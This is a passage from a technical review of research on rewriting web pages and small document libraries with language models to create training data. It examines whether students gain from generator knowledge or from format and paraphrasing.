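Niklaus and colleagues tested five sizes of Gemma 3, a family of open models from Google, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They had each model rewrite pages from the same high-quality selection of FineWeb, a large open web collection, as math word problems with worked solutions. They then trained student models of four sizes on 21 billion tokens, with the same half-and-half mixture of rewrites and original pages as in the test of summaries. The scores below average 12 benchmarks, weighted so that six task categories count equally.

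| Student | Web text alone | 270M generator | 1B | 4B | 12B | 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.59 | 10.96 | 12.14 | 11.50 | 11.49 | 11.50 |
| 1.2B | 11.82 | 13.80 | 15.31 | 15.06 | 14.68 | 14.76 |
| 2.9B | 12.67 | 13.80 | 15.97 | 14.75 | 16.40 | 15.72 |
| 6.2B | 13.38 | 14.39 | 16.85 | 16.69 | 17.06 | 16.69 |

The 1.2-billion-parameter student gained 2.0 points from the smallest generator's rewrites and 3.5 from the 1-billion-parameter generator's. It gained only 2.9 points from the rewrites of the largest generator, which has 27 billion parameters. For every student, the 1-billion-parameter generator came within half a point of the best result. Niklaus and colleagues conclude that a generator needs about 1 billion parameters and that using a larger one is not worthwhile.

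Across repeated runs with different random seeds, scores of students trained on rewrites had a standard deviation of 0.16 to 0.20 points, so two runs can easily differ by 0.3 points by chance. Increasing the generator from 270 million to 1 billion parameters raised scores by 1.2 to 2.5 points, far more than that. The 1.2-billion-parameter student's score fell by 0.25 points when the generator grew from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters, which could be due to chance.

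The true noise is probably larger, because the repeated runs used a different generator and prompt, and they reused the same rewrites each time, so they don't measure how much results vary with what a generator writes. With the 2.9-billion-parameter student, the 4-billion generator did 1.2 points worse than the next smaller one and 1.7 points worse than the next larger one, which no theory of distillation predicts. The grid is good evidence for a plateau, but it is too noisy to rank the generators on that plateau.

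### Arithmetic improved while reading comprehension got worse

The averages combine tasks that moved in opposite directions. On GSM8K, a set of school-level math word problems, the 1.2-billion-parameter student scored 10.60, 12.36, 13.51, 13.96 and 14.30 as the generator's size increased, compared with 10.85 for web text alone. Distillation predicts this steady rise with generator size, and GSM8K is the task closest to the prompt. The web pages don't contain the worked solutions, so a student that learns from better solutions is learning from the generator's skill. Scores on WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what a pronoun refers to, also rose at every step, from 2.90 to 4.25.

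On SQuAD v2, which asks questions about a passage and includes some that the passage can't answer, the scores were 44.42, 53.81 (the 1-billion generator), 46.03, 43.39 and 42.08 (the 27-billion generator). Web text alone gave 34.54. SQuAD v2 makes up a twelfth of the average, so the 1-billion generator's 11.7-point lead there adds 0.98 points to its overall lead over the 27-billion one. That overall lead is only 0.55 points, so the 27-billion generator was ahead on the other 11 benchmarks together.

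Leaving out SQuAD v2 and recomputing the average from the published task scores gives the five generators 11.65, 12.17, 12.83, 12.51 and 12.68. The scores still plateau, but starting at 4 billion parameters instead of 1 billion. The plateau therefore depends partly on the choice of tests, and a suite with more mathematics might not show one.

### Prompts and model families matter more than size

Niklaus and colleagues compared 12 prompts, all with Gemma 3 1B as the generator. The average score ranged from 11.81, for a prompt to extract knowledge and restate it in plain prose, to 15.31, for word problems. That spread of 3.5 points is more than five times the spread between the four larger generators. Rewriting pages as tables followed by a question gave 14.83, a prompt for varied questions and answers gave 14.58, and paraphrasing in the style of Wikipedia gave 13.14.

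If good prompts worked by drawing out more of a generator's knowledge, a larger generator should produce better training data with them. Niklaus and colleagues compared the 1-billion-parameter and 12-billion-parameter Gemma models on four other prompts, each applied to high-quality and low-quality pages. The larger model did better in two of the eight comparisons.

The 12-billion generator's biggest advantage over the 1-billion generator, 14.79 against 13.73, came from continuing high-quality pages, where everything it writes is new material. That looks like distillation, but the advantage disappeared with low-quality pages. Its biggest disadvantage came from summarizing high-quality pages. The student scored 11.54 with its summaries, slightly below web text alone, and 13.02 with the 1-billion generator's. This is some evidence against the idea, central to DatologyAI's summary test, that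 summaries help because they are dense, since a stronger model should condense better. However, the larger model's summaries may have been so short that the experimenters had to repeat them more often to fill the token budget.

Niklaus and colleagues also gave four of the prompts to small models from six families. On average, students trained on rewrites from Hugging Face's SmolLM2 scored 16.55, and those trained on rewrites from Falcon 3 scored 15.54. Average scores for the other four, Granite 3.1, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3, ranged from 14.49 to 14.87. The versions of SmolLM2, Falcon 3 and Qwen 3 tested all have 1.7 billion parameters, so size can't explain the 2-point gap between SmolLM2 and Qwen 3.

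Mathematical ability can't explain it either. When asked to write word problems, Qwen 3 got 78.9% of its equations right and SmolLM2 got 57.3%. Almost a quarter of SmolLM2's word problems contained no digits.

Niklaus and colleagues blame "template collapse", in which a very consistent generator produces repetitive text and a student model soon stops learning from it. They found that 10,000 word problems from Qwen 3 had only 40 different openings, defined as the first ten characters, and that 7,619 of the problems shared the same one. SmolLM2 produced 1,897 different openings.

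The other families fit this account poorly. Gemma 3 produced 1,857 openings, nearly as many as SmolLM2, yet its students scored 1.8 points lower. Falcon 3 produced 476 and came second. Across the generators' outputs, Niklaus and colleagues report a correlation of −0.29 between consistent formatting and student performance. If the relationship is linear, formatting accounts for only about 8% of the variation. They also suggest that SmolLM2's instruction tuning included rewriting. That seems at least as plausible, and it would mean the difference comes from rewriting skill rather than knowledge.

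### Llama generators from 1 to 70 billion parameters

DatologyAI also found a plateau, but at a larger generator size. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports that the company's usual 1-billion-parameter student scored 47.3%, 48.8% and 49.2% with rewrites from Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, respectively, and 45.5% with repeated web text. The smallest generator had the same architecture as the student and still produced about half the gain of the largest. But Meta had trained it on far more than the student's 20 billion tokens, so the two were not equally capable.

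The company also compared generators from four model families at 7 to 14 billion parameters, and the generators' own benchmark scores are available for this comparison.

| Generator | Its own benchmark average | Student's average |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 59.6% | 49.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 66.0% | 48.9% |
| Phi-4-14B | 66.6% | 49.5% |

The weakest generator produced the best student. DatologyAI infers that rephrasing is a simple skill that most models have, and that a model's general ability does not predict how well it rephrases. Four generators are too few to rule out a relationship, and the student scores differ by only 1 point. The comparison is good evidence that student scores do not rise steeply with generator strength in this range. But all four generators were much stronger than the student, so it cannot show what would happen with a generator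 no stronger than the student.

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* extends the range to 70 billion parameters. The study used Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters to rewrite web documents, and trained about 200 students with 1 billion parameters on mixtures containing 0.5% to 20% rewritten text. Text from the 8-billion generator consistently gave lower held-out loss than text from the 3-billion one. The 70-billion generator's questions and answers were about as useful as the 8-billion generator's, but its polished prose was consistently worse.

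The test was not very sensitive to distillation, so this result is not strong evidence against it. Each student saw only 5 billion tokens, of which at most 1 billion were synthetic. Held-out loss also penalizes an unusual style, and the paper lists stylistic artefacts and reduced diversity among the possible reasons for the 70-billion generator's poor results.

### When the generator has to supply the content

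The case for large generators comes from REWIRE, a method that gives them a more demanding task. *Recycling the Web* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2025) introduced it to rewrite web documents of moderate or low quality that developers would normally throw away. Llama-3.3-70B receives each document as a draft, with instructions to work out the text's purpose, reason about how an expert would achieve it, and write an improved version that is no shorter. A classifier then keeps the best 10% of the results.

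Students trained on a mix of these rewrites and high-quality web text had a higher average score over 22 tasks than students trained only on the high-quality web text, repeated about four times. The gain was 1.0 points for a 1-billion-parameter student, 1.3 for a 3-billion one and 2.5 for a 7-billion one. About 82% of the selected rewrites came from documents that would have failed the quality filter.

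Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the method relies on the generator's knowledge. One of their examples starts from a spam page of random words, with scattered phrases such as "insert excel into onenote". The generator rewrote it as an orderly guide to three ways of putting an Excel spreadsheet into OneNote. Only the topic came from the page, so anything a student model learns from the guide about using OneNote is distilled from the generator. The 7-billion-parameter student's score on a group of world-knowledge tests rose from 51.3% to 54.3%.

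REWIRE's developers chose a 70-billion-parameter generator because they thought the task needed one, but they did not try a smaller one. Niklaus and colleagues tested smaller generators from the Gemma family, using the REWIRE prompt and a 1.2-billion-parameter student. The student's score rose from 13.29 with the 270-million-parameter generator to 13.73 at 1 billion and 14.58 at 4 billion, then fell to 14.33 and 14.24 with the two larger generators. They suggest that a small model struggles with the prompt's several steps. If so, the improvement up to 4 billion parameters reflects the generator's ability to follow instructions more than its knowledge.

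That test is inconclusive because Niklaus and colleagues applied the prompt to high-quality pages. A 27-billion-parameter generator can add little to a page that is already clear and informative. It can add much more to spam, where a larger model's knowledge should matter most. None of these studies compared generator sizes using the REWIRE prompt on the low-quality pages it was designed for.

Some indirect evidence suggests that a large generator isn't necessary even then. *RePro* describes a 4-billion-parameter generator trained by reinforcement learning, with one reward for quality and three for faithfulness to the source. It rewrote documents from the same web collection that REWIRE used. Students with 400 million and 1.4 billion parameters did better when trained on its rewrites than on those of REWIRE's 70-billion-parameter generator, which was free to add material. The rewards could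 have carried some of a stronger model's judgement into the data, but the comparison weakens the claim that REWIRE's gains depend on a 70-billion-parameter model's knowledge.

### Practice with the format of the test

The format of the rewritten data could explain why the generator's size matters so little. Even a small generator can turn a page into questions and answers, and if the student improves because it trains on that format, a larger generator would not improve it further.

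Scores on SQuAD v2 give some support to this. Of the 12 prompts that Niklaus and colleagues tried with Gemma 3 1B, four produce questions with answers: varied questions, FAQs, word problems, and tables followed by a question. Students trained on the output of these four scored between 47.4 and 53.8, while those trained on the output of the other eight scored between 34.5 and 45.5. The word problems are in the higher group even though they have little to do with finding answers in a passage.

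Rewrites without questions also helped, so format isn't the whole explanation. Wikipedia-style paraphrases raised the SQuAD score from 34.5 to 42.9, about half the improvement from varied questions. Tutorials mixed with web text raised it to 45.5, but a student trained only on tutorials scored 33.9, no better than one trained only on web text. For tutorials, the mixture seems to have mattered more than the format of either half.

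Nguyen and colleagues' results show an even clearer sign of test practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter student on web pages followed by questions and answers from Nemotron-CC, an Nvidia dataset. It scored 38.0% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, while a student trained on web text alone scored 25.1%, about what guessing would give. Yet their average scores over 22 tasks were nearly the same, at 36.3 and 36.2. If the questions had mainly taught knowledge or general skill, the first student should have improved more on other tasks. Nguyen and colleagues also suggest that the MMLU gain may come from the similar format of the training questions and the exam, though the two students' web pages had been filtered differently.

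DatologyAI tested the effect of format without using a generator. It raised the share of naturally conversational web text, such as FAQs, forums and customer support pages, from 3.7% to 50% of a student's training data. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* reports that the average score rose from 43.2% to 44.1%, and that a 20% share was enough for almost all of the improvement. The gain was about a quarter of what the company got from rewriting with an 8-billion-parameter model. This probably understates the effect of format, since a customer support page looks much less like an exam than a generated question does.

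If students are specializing in test-like text, they should get worse at something else. Niklaus and colleagues report scores on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a description of an everyday scene. Students trained with tables that SmolLM2 wrote from FineWeb pages scored 7.66, close to the 7.51 from FineWeb pages alone. A student trained on DCLM scored 9.25, but most of that gap comes from the difference between the two web collections. HellaSwag scores did fall, to between 6.05 and 6.99, when students trained on rewrites with no web text, while three of the four formats still raised SQuAD scores well above those for web text.

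Rewritten data could raise benchmark scores by leaking test questions, as well as by giving the model practice with their format. To check for leaks, Niklaus and colleagues counted training documents that share a run of ten words with a benchmark item. They found 735 such documents per billion tokens in rewrites made with their own four prompts, and 841 in the original web pages. Most matches were with benchmarks other than SQuAD v2, so leaked questions are unlikely to explain the large gains on that benchmark. The count can't rule out leakage altogether, because generators reword text, and a reworded test question would no longer share a run of ten words with the original.

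### Parameter count and capability

All of these comparisons use parameter count as a proxy for how much a generator has learned, but it is a poor one when generators and students have had such different amounts of training. The computation needed to train a model is roughly proportional to its parameters times its training tokens. The 6.2-billion-parameter student was trained on only 21 billion tokens. A 1-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, a modest amount for a recent small model, would have used about 15 times as much computation and may well have learned more than the student.

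A small generator may also pass on knowledge it got from a larger model. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (Busbridge, Shidani et al., 2025) lists Google's Gemma among the model families that have used distillation in pretraining, citing a report on the generation before Gemma 3. If Google kept the method, Gemma 3 1B learned partly from a much stronger model, and its rewrites could pass on some of what it learned. The same would apply to SmolLM2 if a larger model wrote its rewriting exercises. Small models still can't store as many facts as large ones, so the amount they pass on would vary with size, but by less than the parameter counts suggest.

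The smallest generators are therefore the most informative. Niklaus and colleagues used a tutorial prompt to generate rewrites with SmolLM2 models of 135 million, 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters, then trained 1.2-billion-parameter students on them. The students scored 12.69, 14.45 and 15.88, compared with 11.82 for web text alone. The 360-million-parameter generator, less than a third of the student's size, produced almost two thirds of the largest gain. It seems unlikely that so small a model supplied most of that gain from its own knowledge of facts. Scores were still rising at 1.7 billion parameters, though, and the SmolLM2 family has no larger model with which to test where they would level off.

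### Teachers that are too strong

A plateau can also appear when distillation is the only thing happening. Busbridge and colleagues trained students to match a teacher's full next-token probabilities, with no separate loss for the actual text. Their models ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, with up to 512 billion tokens of training. They found that a teacher's size and amount of training affect the student only through the teacher's own loss, $L_T$. The student's loss follows the formula

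$$L_S = L_T + \frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde{L}_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha'}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta'}}\right)^{\gamma'}$$

Here $N_S$ is the student's parameter count, $D_S$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $\tilde{L}_S$ is the loss it would reach by ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the experiments. As the teacher improves, the first term shrinks and the second term, which measures how far the student falls short of imitating the teacher, grows. A better teacher helps the student at first, but beyond some point the second term grows faster than the first shrinks, and a stronger teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap.

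A flat or falling curve therefore doesn't prove that distillation is absent. The formula also predicts that the best teacher becomes stronger as the student grows, and the Gemma grid shows a hint of this. The best generator had 1 billion parameters for the two smaller students and 12 billion for the two larger ones. The 27-billion generator trailed the 1-billion one by 0.64 points with the smallest student, and by 0.55, 0.25 and 0.16 points with successively larger ones. Most of these differences are close to the noise, but a capacity gap would produce the same trend.

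The analogy is limited because the students in Busbridge and colleagues' experiments had to match the teacher's probability for every possible token, while a student trained on rewrites sees only the words the generator chose, and those words are tied to a source page. A large generator's rewrite of a simple page is not necessarily harder to learn from than a small generator's. The pattern could also arise because larger students are better at learning from the more accurate solutions that larger generators write.

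A second prediction from Busbridge and colleagues would be easier to test. Given enough data, a student that trains directly on human text always catches up with a distilled one, though larger students take longer. A gain that came from distillation should therefore shrink as students train on more fresh web text. Every student in the Gemma grid stopped at 21 billion tokens, which is too early to tell whether the larger students' gains would shrink.

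## Learning a small library from a weak generator and from the student itself

A student that starts from random parameters begins far behind even a small generator. Researchers can avoid this by starting with a trained model. They choose a small library of documents that the model has barely seen, have a generator rewrite them, and continue training the model on the rewrites. The generator can then be about as capable as the student, or be the student itself.

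### The QuALITY library

*Synthetic continued pretraining* (Yang, Band and colleagues, 2024) introduced the test that most of this research uses. The test is built from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension benchmark. Its library has 265 articles and short books, ranging from science fiction to journalism, which average about 5,000 tokens and total 1.3 million. Each has 10 to 20 four-option multiple-choice questions. A question like "What does the author think about…" makes no sense without the article, so Yang and colleagues added the article's title and author to every question. This gave them 4,609 questions that a model can attempt closed-book (without seeing the articles).

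Their student was Llama 3 8B Base, which has had no instruction tuning. It scored 39.5% before training, while random guessing would give 25%. GPT-4-Turbo scored 51.3% closed-book and 86.1% with the article in its prompt. Yang and colleagues took the large gap between these two scores as a sign that the library is obscure enough for the test. Some of GPT-4-Turbo's 12-point closed-book lead over the student may reflect better guessing rather than knowledge of the articles.

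A generator that rewrites an article has it in the prompt, so how well it understands the text matters more than what it remembers. Llama 3 8B Base scored only 60.4% when a retrieval system searched the library and put relevant excerpts in its prompt, even though the search found the right article 99.6% of the time. Seeing whole articles helped GPT-4-Turbo, but it also understands text much better. Its rewrites could spell out conclusions that the student would have missed, which is the most likely way for distillation to occur here.

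Training on the articles themselves did not work. Yang and colleagues tuned the number of passes and the share of general web text mixed in to limit forgetting, but the student still scored below 39.5%. They suspect that heavy training on such a narrow set of texts harmed the student's general English, and that one wording per fact was too little to learn from.

### EntiGraph and a weaker generator

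Their own method, EntiGraph, uses two prompts. In the first, the generator lists the important entities in a document, such as people, places and concepts. In the second, it gets the document again with two or three of those entities and describes how they relate in the text. On the Maren page, the entities might be Ilse Maren, Bergen, the road office and the Halsund bridge. These make six pairs and four triples, so one page leads to ten texts. Thirty entities would make 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. The variety comes from the combinations, so the generator doesn't have to produce new angles by itself.

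GPT-4-Turbo wrote 455 million tokens this way, or 350 for every token in the library. After training on them, the student reached 56.2%, a gain of 16.7 points, which is 80% of the gain from retrieval. The gain was log-linear, so each doubling of the synthetic text added about the same number of points. Plain rephrasings from three fixed prompts helped less, and the student's score rose more slowly as their number grew. Yang and colleagues stopped generating them at 38 million tokens.

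They explain the gain with a mathematical model in which the generator contributes no knowledge. The source documents state some relations between entities, and the student memorizes only the relations it reads. At each step the generator picks two entities at random. If a chain of stated relations leads from one to the other, it writes out how the first relates to every entity along the chain. After $t$ steps, the share of all relations that the student knows is approximately

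$$\mathrm{Acc}(t) \approx p + C\Big(1-\sum_{k}\mu(k)\,(1-a_k)^t\Big)$$

Here $p$ is the share that the source states outright, and $C$ is the further share that follows from it. The pairs that make up $C$ fall into groups, with $\mu(k)$ the proportion in group $k$ and $a_k$ the chance that one step covers a given pair in that group. Easy pairs get covered early and hard ones late, which can produce a long stretch of roughly log-linear growth. The formula fits the measured accuracies closely, but it has enough free parameters to fit many smooth curves. It also implies that accuracy should stop rising once the generator has written out everything that follows from the library. A generator that added its own knowledge could raise accuracy further. Accuracy was still rising at 455 million tokens, so the experiment can't show whether this happened.

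In the dissertation *Continually self-improving AI*, Yang tested for distillation more directly by replacing GPT-4-Turbo with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and keeping the prompts, training settings and student the same. Accuracy again rose log-linearly, with no sign of levelling off at 334 million tokens, where the student passed GPT-4-Turbo's closed-book score of 51.3%. The weaker generator therefore produced a gain of at least 11.8 points, or 70% of the gain from GPT-4-Turbo's larger corpus. Rephrasings by the same Llama model did worse.

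With EntiGraph prompts, GPT-4-Turbo and Llama gave lines of about the same slope, with Llama's lower throughout. With the generator held fixed, EntiGraph and rephrasing gave different slopes. Suppose accuracy after $n$ synthetic tokens is $a + b\log n$. If Llama's line is lower by $\delta$, matching GPT-4-Turbo's accuracy takes $e^{\delta/b}$ times as many tokens of Llama's text, whatever the value of $n$. This pattern would appear if GPT-4-Turbo were better at writing the same kind of text. It would also appear if GPT-4-Turbo were better at interpreting the source and put slightly more insight into every rewrite, so the difference in level could still be distillation.

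A check of 150 sentences from GPT-4-Turbo's corpus suggests that such insight might be in the model's interpretations of the text. The researchers judged 53% of the sentences to be subjective and found that the article supported 94% of the rest. So the generator invented few facts but added a lot of interpretation, which many QuALITY questions require.

The two Llama models in the control also differ. The generator is a later release that Meta had trained to follow instructions, while the student was a base model. The test asks for step-by-step reasoning before each answer, and a base model trained on hundreds of millions of tokens of orderly explanation might get better at this whatever the explanations are about. Rephrasings by the same generator should teach many of the same habits, so this improvement is unlikely to explain all of EntiGraph's advantage over them, but it could explain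 part of the gain that both kinds of text produced.

### The same model as generator and student

Kotha, Schmidt and Hashimoto (2025), in *Self-Improvement via Synthetic Data Augmentation*, closed this gap by using Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as both generator and student. The model rephrased each QuALITY article many times, using the four WRAP prompts of Maini and colleagues, and then trained on the rephrased articles. A second copy trained on the original articles for up to the same 840 million tokens, or about 650 passes through the library.

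Training on the original articles raised accuracy by at most 3.5 points, while training on the model's own rephrasings raised it by 16.6. Accuracy kept rising log-linearly even after hundreds of versions of each article. The student cannot have learned this from a more capable model, because none was used. GPT-4-Turbo's text gave Yang and colleagues' student a similar gain of 16.7 points, although the starting models and the amounts of text differ. Kotha and colleagues compare the 16.6-point gain with a gain of 21.86 points from retrieval, a figure they attribute to the EntiGraph paper. That paper's own figures give 20.86, for the base model.

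Kotha and colleagues' rephrasings did much better than those of Yang and colleagues, who had concluded that paraphrasing scales poorly. One likely reason is that Kotha and colleagues included the prompt for questions and answers, which Yang and colleagues left out of their baseline. Kotha and colleagues also trained on about 22 times as much rephrased text.

Kotha and colleagues then varied the generator. For the 8-billion-parameter student, at up to 420 million tokens, moving from a 3-billion to an 8-billion Llama generator added 3.8 points, and moving from there to a 70-billion one added another 1.2. Neither of the two smaller generators is more capable than the student, so the 3.8 points must come from better rewriting. Only the 1.2 points can come from a stronger model's knowledge, and better rewriting may explain some of those too.

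If the gain from self-generated text grew by equal steps from zero after one pass to 16.6 points at 840 million tokens, it would have been about 15 points at 420 million. The gain from the 3-billion generator's text would then be about 11 points, though that generator is less than half the student's size. This is a rough estimate, but training on text from a generally weaker model seems to give the student most of the gain it gets from its own text.

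Kotha and colleagues also tried to give the generator more knowledge of the subject, without making it larger, by training it on the library before having it rephrase the articles. Students did no better with its text than with the original generator's. They attribute this to the simplicity of rephrasing, since a model that has an article in its prompt gains little from also having memorized it. The result also makes it less likely that a student could improve repeatedly by becoming the generator for the next round.

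Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SPA*, ran a similar control with a different model and library. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote 200 Wikipedia passages from the SQuAD benchmark and trained on 120 million tokens of its own text, about 4,000 times the length of the passages. Its closed-book accuracy rose from 31.3% to 86.9% with plain rephrasings. It rose to 91.3% with seven prompts based on research into human learning, such as prompts to write a case study or a discussion between two readers. The same model answers 91.4% correctly when given the passages.

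### When a stronger generator helped

Other experiments on QuALITY found larger differences between generators. Tang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on 27 million tokens from several generators and compared a plain question-and-answer prompt with their seven prompts.

| Generator | Questions and answers | Seven prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 53.0% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o | 51.3% | 55.5% |
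| gpt-oss-120b | 47.5% | 52.3% |

The choice of generator changed accuracy by up to 5.5 points and the choice of prompts by 4 to 5 points. Tang and colleagues infer that gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, is weaker than GPT-4-Turbo at this task. But they measure strength by how well the student did, so they can't tell from this comparison whether the difference lies in knowledge, reading ability or style.

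*Synthetic Mixed Training* (Han, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared four ways of generating data, with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct again training on data it had generated itself. Questions with explained answers worked better than any of the three kinds of rewritten document, but accuracy levelled off below retrieval with all four. Using a 70-billion-parameter Llama as the generator instead improved results by 4.5% on average for the documents, but by only 0.1% for the questions and answers.

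These figures only partly fit the plateau that researchers found in pretraining. According to the appendix, the 8-billion-parameter model generated the questions in all experiments, so the larger model probably contributed only the explained answers. If the choice of questions determines what the student learns, this comparison would miss most of the larger generator's influence and couldn't show that a stronger model adds nothing to questions and answers.

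Training on an equal mix of questions and documents written with the 70-billion-parameter generator raised the student's score to 67.0%, compared with 65.3% for retrieval. Han and colleagues report that the stronger generator improved results with the mixture substantially more than the 8-billion-parameter one did. The student may have beaten retrieval, where it reads the library itself, because the larger model read the library better, which would be distillation. It may also have gained from practice at answering or from more varied documents. The same-model results show that a large gain is possible without a teacher, but not that a teacher has nothing to add.

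### Invented companies and anatomy textbooks

If a library describes things that don't exist, even a strong generator can't already know the facts in it. In *Knowledge-Instruct*, Ovadia, Brief and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write overviews, product catalogues and financial reports for 23 fictional companies. GPT-4o-mini then extracted facts from these documents and paraphrased each one several times. The paraphrases became the answers to simple instructions, such as a request for a fact about a company. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct scored 0% on 690 open-ended questions before training and 81.8% afterwards. GPT-4o-mini had no prior knowledge of the companies, so the correct facts must have come from the documents.

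The method again made a large difference. The same student scored 4.2% after training on the documents, 17.7% on rephrasings and 53.5% on EntiGraph text. Ovadia and colleagues also repeated their procedure with Llama extracting the facts for its own training. Llama often listed the same fact more than once in different words, and the researchers concluded that this accidental paraphrasing helped the student. They found no need for a very large generator.

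Self-generated text helped much less with anatomy. Kotha and colleagues trained their model on *Gray's Anatomy* and tested it on the anatomy questions in MMLU. Training on the original textbook raised accuracy by at most 1.5 points, and training on the model's own rephrasings raised it by at most 3.0. Using a simple keyword search to put textbook passages in the prompt raised it by 12.6. The anatomy test has 135 questions, so these gains correspond to about 2, 4 and 17 more correct answers. The difference between the two training gains could easily be chance, but the lead from keyword search is too large to dismiss as chance. Two other MMLU subjects gave similarly weak results.

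The retrieval result rules out the explanation that the textbook lacks useful information. Kotha and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from how closely the questions match the text. People wrote the QuALITY questions about those articles, whereas MMLU's questions were probably not based on the textbook. An EntiGraph result from *Continually self-improving AI* fits this suggestion. The student's score on Coursera exam questions rose from 48.3% to 53.9% after training on text derived from the same courses' lectures.

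If they are right, the same-model control favours self-teaching most when the test covers what the documents emphasize. A stronger generator might write more about the anatomical facts that examiners care about. Any gain from that would be distillation, and Kotha and colleagues do not report whether a larger generator would have improved the anatomy score.

### Teaching itself with the document in view

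A model can learn from itself because the generator has the document in its prompt and the student does not, although both start with the same parameters. *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) uses this difference deliberately. In one application, a model solves a problem with written working, and the researchers then fine-tune the same model to give its final answer directly, without the working.

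For a document $d$, a question $x$ and an answer $y$, with $\theta_0$ for the model's starting parameters and $\theta$ for the parameters in training, the loss is

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid d,x)}\big[-\log p_{\theta}(y\mid x)\big]$$

The model writes the answers with the document in context, and the student has to predict them without it. Suppose the model gives Bergen a probability of 0.99 as Maren's birthplace with her page in context and 0.02 without it. If we count all other answers as one alternative, the divergence between the two distributions is about 5.5 bits. Training can remove this divergence even though the two copies of the model are equally capable.

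Researchers call this context distillation, but it isn't distillation as defined here if what the student learns comes from the document. The generator uses its ability to read, but the student has that ability too.

Later studies apply the idea to whole documents. In *Context Distillation as Latent Memory Management* (2026), the base model answers synthetic questions while reading a document, and the student trains on those answers so that it can respond without the document. The benchmark's own questions and answers are used only in the final test. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (2026), the student writes its own attempts, and a copy of it with extra context acts as the teacher and corrects them. Accuracy reached 75% when the teacher saw only the article and 89% when it also saw a worked answer. The worked answers added information beyond the article, so whoever supplied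 them contributed to the extra 14 points.

If a student learns only to reproduce its own open-book answers, its accuracy with the passages should roughly limit its accuracy without them. Tang and colleagues' result on SQuAD closely fits this prediction, with 91.3% accuracy without the passages and 91.4% with them. A student could still exceed the limit, because a model that rewrites an article hundreds of times may notice connections it would miss in a single reading, and conclusions it reaches repeatedly may be more reliable than any one answer.

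Some of what the student learns may have nothing to do with the document. Han and colleagues mixed QuALITY documents with questions and answers about medical records from another benchmark, LongHealth. A student trained on this mix did better on QuALITY than one trained on the documents alone. Medical records can't teach a model about science fiction stories, so the questions must have taught it something more general, such as how to recall a fact and reason from it. The 70-billion-parameter generator wrote the text in this experiment, so some of that skill could have come from a stronger model. Questions about QuALITY itself helped even more, so the content mattered too.

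The same effect could also contribute to the self-generated gains. Han and colleagues' test asks for a short explanation followed by an answer, and training on answers without explanations gave poor accuracy. A model can already produce explanations when asked, but training on its own examples may make it do so more reliably. This gain would come from format and would not require a stronger generator.

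### Paraphrases as protection against overfitting

The repetition baseline in the same-model control has a weakness, because a model that reads the same articles hundreds of times may begin to memorize their exact wording and lose abilities it had before. Rephrasings would then look good partly because they do less damage. When Ovadia and colleagues trained Llama on a collection of news articles, its score on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 77.6% to 65.5% with the original articles and to 69.6% with rephrasings.

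Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, studied when paraphrasing helps. They collected 36 computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports that were newer than the training data of OLMo-2, a family of open models. They then continued training the models on general web text and inserted the documents, or rewrites of them, at every step. They kept the number of tokens about the documents the same in each comparison.

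In a smaller experiment with six of the documents and a batch of 64 sequences per training step, the 7-billion-parameter model improved for about 20 exposures to the original text and then got sharply worse. With nine paraphrases of each document in rotation, it kept improving until about 40 exposures. The advantage of paraphrasing shrank as the batch grew. At 256 sequences, the model that read only the originals did nearly as well as the one that read paraphrases on questions that required inference. Larger batches contain more general text for each inserted document, and Lee and colleagues think this prevents overfitting much as paraphrases do.

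Kotha and colleagues used batches of 4 sequences, with instruction data making up only 10% of the tokens. In this kind of setting, paraphrases should help most and repetition should fail soonest. However, the 3.5 points for repetition were their best result at any training length, so a collapse after hundreds of passes doesn't explain the low figure. Yang and colleagues also tuned the share of general text in their baseline, and repetition still didn't help. Overfitting probably limits how much a model can learn from the original wording, and paraphrases let it train for longer. A repetition baseline with much more general text in each batch would show how much of the 13-point difference remains.

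Lee and colleagues found a benefit that overfitting doesn't explain. They had GPT-5-mini rewrite the documents as blog posts, textbook chapters and forum questions, which they call auxiliary views. With 1,024 sequences per step, the 7-billion-parameter model answered 37.2% of factual questions correctly after training on the originals, 37.5% with paraphrases added, and 40.3% with both paraphrases and auxiliary views added. On questions that required inference, the corresponding scores were 42.1%, 41.7% and 49.2%. The auxiliary views contained the exact answer phrases less often than the originals or the paraphrases, so the model was not just seeing the answers more often.

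GPT-5-mini is much more capable than the student, so the gain could again come from distillation. To test this, Lee and colleagues regenerated the views with eleven generator configurations. The student's factual accuracy stayed between 38.5% and 40.5%, compared with 37.7% for paraphrases alone. This accuracy barely correlated with the generator's size ($r=-0.11$, across six models of known size) or with the generator's own accuracy on the facts ($r=-0.18$, across ten). The best views came from gpt-oss-20b, which had the lowest accuracy on the facts. They found a correlation only with the amount of text that a generator wrote ($r=0.68$).

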